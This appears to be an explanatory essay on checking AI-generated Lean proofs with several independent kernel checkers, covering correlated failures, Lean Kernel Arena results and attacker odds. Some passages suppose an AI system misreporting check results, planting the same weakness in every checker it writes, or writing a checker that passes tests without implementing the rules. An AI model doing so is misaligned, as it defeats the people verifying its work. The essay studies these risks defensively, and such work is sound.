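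Nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all read an export file. If the exporter wrote a definition incorrectly, it would probably make the same mistake in both the challenge and the solution, so the two statements would still match. The official kernel's replay and Sutherland's lean4lean run avoided this risk by reading the compiled files directly, but those files are more exposed to hostile code.

Faulty hardware is unlikely to explain the agreement, because Sutherland, Rubinstein and Schiller used separate machines and dozens of other people produced the same export file.

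Claude is a less obvious common factor. Besides helping to find the proof, it wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run their checks. An AI system that had produced a false proof could in principle also misreport the results of checking it. There is no sign that this happened, and other people can use the published logs, scripts and export file to repeat the work without Claude. Nanoda is especially useful because Chris Bailey wrote it before the proof existed, and anyone with a large enough computer can download the export file and run nanoda on it in about half an hour.

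## How much protection several checkers give

Lean's developers were already advising users to export their proofs and run several external checkers on them before AI systems began finding bugs in Lean's kernel. According to Breitner, they hoped that a bug in one checker would not be in another. An ensemble of checkers makes this advice a strict rule, counting a proof as valid only if every checker accepts it. How much this protects against errors depends on how often checkers go wrong on the same proof, and on whether the proof's author is trying to make that happen.

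### What unanimous acceptance would have stopped

The table assumes an ensemble of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, each in its latest version at the time and working from an export file.

| What went wrong | Which programs accepted the bad proof, or would have | Would unanimous acceptance have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or misleading formal statement | All three | No |
| False axiom from native evaluation | All three, unless the user restricts the axioms | No, but a list of permitted axioms would |
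| Theorem that never reached the kernel (DeepSeek) | None, since they had nothing to check | Only if someone also looks for the theorem in the file |
| Malformed number in memory | Official kernel, when it loads compiled files | Yes |
| Stray variable in an opaque declaration | Official kernel, with hostile code beside it | Yes |
| Part of a nested type left unchecked (Collatz) | Official kernel, lean4lean, outdated nanoda | Yes, thanks to nanoda's recent fix |
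| Three bugs from Selsam's first round | Official kernel | Yes, nanoda rejects all three |
| Cache of earlier comparisons | Official kernel | Yes |
| Missing test on propositions | Official kernel, nanoda | Yes, thanks to lean4lean |
| Overflowing reference count | Official kernel; lean4lean uses the same runtime | Yes, thanks to nanoda |
| Bugs in old versions of GMP | Official kernel | Yes, if one of the checkers doesn't use GMP |
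| Two bugs in nanoda | Nanoda | Yes |

More checkers don't help when the statement is wrong, when the user has allowed a false axiom, or when the theorem is missing from the file. In every other case, at least one of the three checkers would probably have rejected the bad proof.

Sometimes, however, only one checker would have rejected an invalid proof. That checker was nanoda for the Collatz disproof and lean4lean for the proof that exploited the missing test on propositions. Someone who ran only the official kernel and nanoda would have accepted the second proof.

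### Why separately written programs fail together

Long before anyone applied this idea to Lean, engineers tried it in N-version programming, first proposed in 1978. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and compares their outputs. With three versions, two correct ones can outvote a faulty one (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). The approach was inspired by hardware, where duplicate parts make a machine much more reliable because they wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that the same conclusion doesn't follow immediately for software, where failures come from design mistakes.

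If failures were independent, their probabilities would multiply, so two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on one in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 programmers each write a version of the same program from common requirements, then ran a million automated tests on each version. Many versions failed on the same inputs. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, quotes their conclusion that for this problem the assumption of independent errors "does not hold". In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson describe the individual versions as extremely reliable, but inputs on which more than one version failed were much more common than independence would predict.

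Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements and pointed out that the experiment had tested only one hypothesis, that versions fail independently. It therefore didn't establish that extra versions are useless, because two programs may fail together a hundred times as often as independence predicts and still be much safer than one.

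Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Their model assumes that the programmers never communicate, and it still predicts that their programs will fail together:

1. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. It is large for inputs that programmers tend to get wrong and close to 0 for easy ones.
2. Two programs by separate authors both fail on x with chance θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
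3. Inputs arrive at random, so the overall chance that both programs fail is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the chance is (mean of θ)² + (variance of θ).

The simple calculation leaves out the variance. It gives the right answer only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on a difficult input and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. But the true rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. Almost all of this comes from the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is 0.000099. When one program fails, the input must be difficult, so the other program has a 10% chance of failing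 too.

Adding a third program to this example lowers the rate of joint failure to one in 100,000. If the programs failed independently, the rate would be one in a billion. Each further program reduces the risk tenfold instead of a thousandfold. That is still useful, but multiplying the failure rates would greatly overestimate the reduction.

### Joint failures in the Lean Kernel Arena

Lean checkers show a similar pattern. In the November results of the Lean Kernel Arena, only 14 of the 97 invalid proofs were accepted by any of the 36 entries. More than half of the wrong acceptances were on files about nested types, which also caused the Collatz bug.

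These results allow a rough test of independence. If each entry had accepted invalid proofs at its observed rate, independently of the others, there would be about four cases, across all pairs of entries, in which both accepted the same invalid proof. There were 29, six of them from two pairs of closely related programs. Excluding those pairs leaves 23 cases, compared with about three expected.

The comparison depends on how many easy tests the suite contains, and people often add a test because some checker has failed it. The comparison also includes unfinished programs that nobody recommends for serious use. The exact ratio is therefore weak evidence about the established checkers, but the failures are concentrated in a few difficult areas, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

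Measuring joint failures among good checkers would be much harder. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one bad proof in a million would pass both of two checkers, one would have to test about three million randomly chosen bad proofs and find that none passed both, and nobody knows what a random sample of bad proofs would look like.

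### An author who searches for a bad proof

Failure rates describe inputs that arrive by chance. If two checkers fail together on one input in ten thousand, an honest author is unlikely to submit such an input. But a million possible inputs contain about 100 of them, and someone who wants a false theorem accepted needs to find only one.

Such a person can defeat the ensemble only if they can find a bug in each checker and exploit all of these bugs with a single proof. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the actual probabilities.

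Suppose each of three checkers has a 50% chance of containing a bug that the attacker can find. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three contain such a bug is 0.5³ = 12.5%. The attacker's chance of success is at most this high, since the bugs may not combine in one proof as easily as those behind the Collatz disproof did.

This 12.5% is the chance that a usable combination of bugs exists, not a failure rate per proof. If one exists, the attacker can use it on every theorem until somebody fixes one of the bugs, however many honest proofs the checkers have handled correctly.

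Replacing one of the three programs with a checker that has only a 2% chance of a findable bug reduces the limit to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.5%. A verified checker might be that good if people have examined its correctness proof and its compiler. Getting below 0.5% with ordinary checkers alone would take eight independent ones. The advantage lasts as attackers improve, if the verified checker remains hard to break. If AI systems raise the chance of a findable bug in an ordinary checker to 90%, the limit rises to about 73% for three ordinary checkers, but only to 1.6% for two ordinary checkers and the verified one.

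Assuming independence is optimistic here too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developers of all three checkers misunderstood the same rule in the same exploitable way, while each checker's overall chance of a findable bug stays at 50%. The limit for three checkers is then about 18%, and it stays above 10% no matter how many checkers with the same misunderstanding are added.

Requiring every checker to accept the proof is also important. Under the two-out-of-three vote that N-version programming often uses, an attacker needs bugs in only two of the checkers. If each checker has a 50% chance of having a findable bug, the chance that at least two of the three do is also 50%, so the ensemble could be no better than a single checker. Voting is reasonable in an aircraft's control system, which has to produce some answer immediately, but a mathematician can wait while people investigate why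 a checker rejected a proof.

### Has an external checker caught a kernel error?

Paulson said he knew of no independent checker that had caught a soundness error in a kernel. This could mean that no checker had rejected a bad proof that the kernel accepted, or that nobody had ever discovered a kernel bug through such a rejection.

Later results contradict what he said about rejection. De Moura reports that nanoda rejected the bad proofs from Selsam's first round, and it also rejected the later exploits of the cache. Running nanoda would have protected someone who received one of these proofs from an untrusted author, even before anyone knew about the bug.

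The 2026 record supports Paulson on how bugs are discovered. People and AI systems found Hulin's and Selsam's bugs by searching the official kernel for weaknesses, and Kumar presented the Collatz disproof as a demonstration. There is no public case from that summer in which an external checker rejected an ordinary proof and someone traced the rejection to a soundness bug in the kernel. A June 2026 talk by Lean claims that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, but gives no example.

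The closest example is a bug in nanoda, an external checker. When the Lean Kernel Arena opened in January 2026, its shared tests showed that nanoda accepted "theorems" whose statements were not propositions. James Hanson asked about the result in the Arena's discussion thread on opening day. Comparing checkers on the same files can therefore expose mistakes, although this comparison used a specially written test.

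The lack of discoveries that Paulson observed is weak evidence against external checkers, because they can reveal a kernel bug only if somebody gives them a proof that exploits it, and honest proofs almost never do. If people had rechecked 1,000 projects, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of triggering a soundness bug by accident, the expected number of discoveries would be 0.01 even with a perfect second checker, so finding none would be likely however well the checkers worked.

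He also objects to the memory that stored proofs take up, and an honest author may reasonably decide that the benefit is too rare to justify storing them. The case for a second checker is much stronger for someone receiving proofs from an AI system they don't trust. That person needs a program that rejects the bad proof, whether or not the developers also learn something new from the rejection.

### Which differences between checkers help

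Two checkers can differ in several ways, and each way exposes different mistakes.

| Difference | Mistakes it can expose | Mistakes that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separately written code | Slips and missing checks in one program | A rule that both authors misunderstood |
| Programming language | Memory errors that one language prevents | The same missing check in both programs |
| Compiler, runtime and libraries | Faulty translation, overflows, wrong arithmetic | Mistakes in the source code |
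| Hardware | Random faults and defective chips | Any mistake in the software |
| Logic | A contradiction or an easily misread rule in one logic | A wrong statement that someone translates faithfully |
| Author | Personal habits, or a weakness that one author planted | Mistakes that most people in the field would make |

Separately written code would have helped most in 2026, because most of the official kernel's soundness bugs were missing or faulty checks in its own code. Lean4lean's code for inductive types was copied from that kernel, so it gave no such protection against the Collatz disproof.

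A change of programming language adds little protection by itself. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not greatly reduce the mistakes that make versions fail together. In the Arena, the six entries that accepted the same invalid proof about nested types are written in five languages (Rust, C++, Lean, Fortran and Vow). The official kernel, written in C++, and nanoda, written in Rust, both lacked the same test on propositions.

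Differences below the source code, such as in libraries or hardware, protect against rarer errors. For example, a checker that doesn't use GMP will catch wrong results caused by old versions of that library, according to Lean (2026). Rerunning the same program on a different kind of computer is easy, but it protects against the least likely kind of error.

Using different logics can make two checkers fail together less often than independence predicts, which the other differences do not. Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that the same inputs are difficult for both programs. If the programs use different methods, each has its own chance of failing on an input x, a(x) for one and b(x) for the other, and the chance that both fail is (mean of a) × (mean of b) + (covariance of a and b). The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the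 pair then does better than independence predicts. For example, if one program fails only on a certain 1% of inputs and the other only on a separate 1%, they never fail together.

HOL Light might provide such a contrast with Lean because its kernel has no built-in inductive types. Proving the same theorem again in HOL Light would avoid the area where Lean checkers have most often shared errors.

### Checkers by the same AI model

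According to Shape of Code, AI has revived interest in N-version programming by making it easy to write many versions of the same program. AI has also made new Lean checkers easy to write, so people could now ask a model for ten more besides con-leche and con-ron.

Ten checkers written by one AI model would not fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee's model fits this case even better than it fits human programmers, because separate runs of one AI model are separate draws from a single pool of possible programs, with the same θ(x). The runs needn't repeat each other's typing errors, but they will tend to get the same rules wrong. The AI model was also probably trained on the public code of the official kernel and nanoda, so it may repeat their mistakes even in a program written from scratch. Models from different companies may have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they learn from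 much of the same text.

Two 2026 papers measure how correlated failures are in programs written by AI. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reuses the specification from Knight and Leveson's experiment and has AI agents write the versions. It varies the programming language, the agent and the underlying model to see whether any of these makes failures less correlated. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers a wider range of tasks, with 224 problems, 12 models, five languages and three ways of prompting, and compares mixed groups of programs with uniform ones.

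Researchers could run a similar experiment on Lean by having several models write checkers from a description of its logic, then counting how often pairs of checkers accepted the same invalid proofs. The proofs would have to be new, because a model trained on the Arena's tests could write a checker that passes them without implementing Lean's rules correctly.

If one AI system wrote the proof and every checker, it could sabotage the checkers by deliberately leaving the same weakness in each, and the calculation for three checkers would no longer apply. A cautious user would count all of that system's unverified checkers as one and include at least one checker that people wrote before the system existed, such as a version of nanoda that the system hasn't edited. Proving a checker correct helps more than adding another checker by the same system, because outsiders can check that proof without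 trusting its author.

### The price of unanimity

Processor time is a small part of what it takes to use several checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists 25 of the 36 entries as able to check all of Mathlib. Together, the four fastest need about five minutes of processor time, less than a sixth of what the official kernel needs alone.

Rejecting valid proofs is a bigger problem. An ensemble fails to accept any valid proof that even one of its members fails to accept, so each extra checker can make the rule stricter than intended. In Lean Kernel Arena, Lean4lean rejects seven of the 150 valid files and con-leche declines six others. An ensemble containing both would therefore fail to accept at least 13 valid files, or 9%. Many of these files are deliberately awkward, so the share should be much lower among ordinary proofs.

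If a checker declines a file, the file should count as unresolved until an updated version of the checker accepts it or an expert explains why its verdict isn't needed. If the other checkers' approval were enough, an attacker could avoid the verified checker by using a feature it doesn't support. In the earlier example with two ordinary checkers and a verified one at 2%, removing the verified checker raises the limit on the attacker's chance of success from 0.5% to 25%.

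Disagreements also take up experts' time. The official kernel and con-leche give opposite verdicts on ten of the Arena's 30 corner cases, and in nine of these con-leche accepts a file that the official kernel rejects. Con-leche's correctness proof suggests that most such differences are harmless, because a checker may fail to recognize that two expressions are equal without ever accepting a false theorem. But if most disagreements are harmless, people may start to ignore them and miss one that matters, because it will look much like the others.

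All the programs also need regular updates. The Collatz disproof passed an old version of nanoda, and an old version of con-leche declined the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean4lean compares Lean's most basic definitions with the ones it expects, so it can fail on files from a different version of Lean. Planned changes to Lean's logic will require updates to every checker at about the same time. A checker that isn't updated in time may reject valid proofs, and a hurried update may introduce a new soundness bug.

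Checkers also help only if people run them. One kernel catches many ordinary mistakes. Xena reports that OpenAI has retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. For much of the mathematics that AI systems now produce, producing a complete formal proof that one checker accepts would reduce the risk more than running a fourth checker on a proof that has passed three.

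The size of export files may become the hardest limit. Mathlib's 2.5 million lines of source produce an export file of 5.9 gigabytes with 112 million lines, and the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced 62 gigabytes. At those ratios, a library of a billion lines would produce an export file of two to four terabytes. De Moura wants a binary format and incremental checking to deal with this.

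Incremental checking will add a record of what the checker accepted before to the trusted base. If a hostile author could alter that record, or replace an old definition without the checker noticing, a false lemma could enter unchecked. Keeping a digital fingerprint of each accepted part would make this much harder. Each checker should also keep its own record, because a shared one would be a single point of failure for all of them.

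Until such methods exist, larger proofs will tend to have fewer checkers. Eleven of the Arena's 36 entries already reject Mathlib, decline it, crash on it or run out of time. Many more would fail on a library several hundred times larger, so the proofs that are hardest for people to read may also have the fewest checkers.
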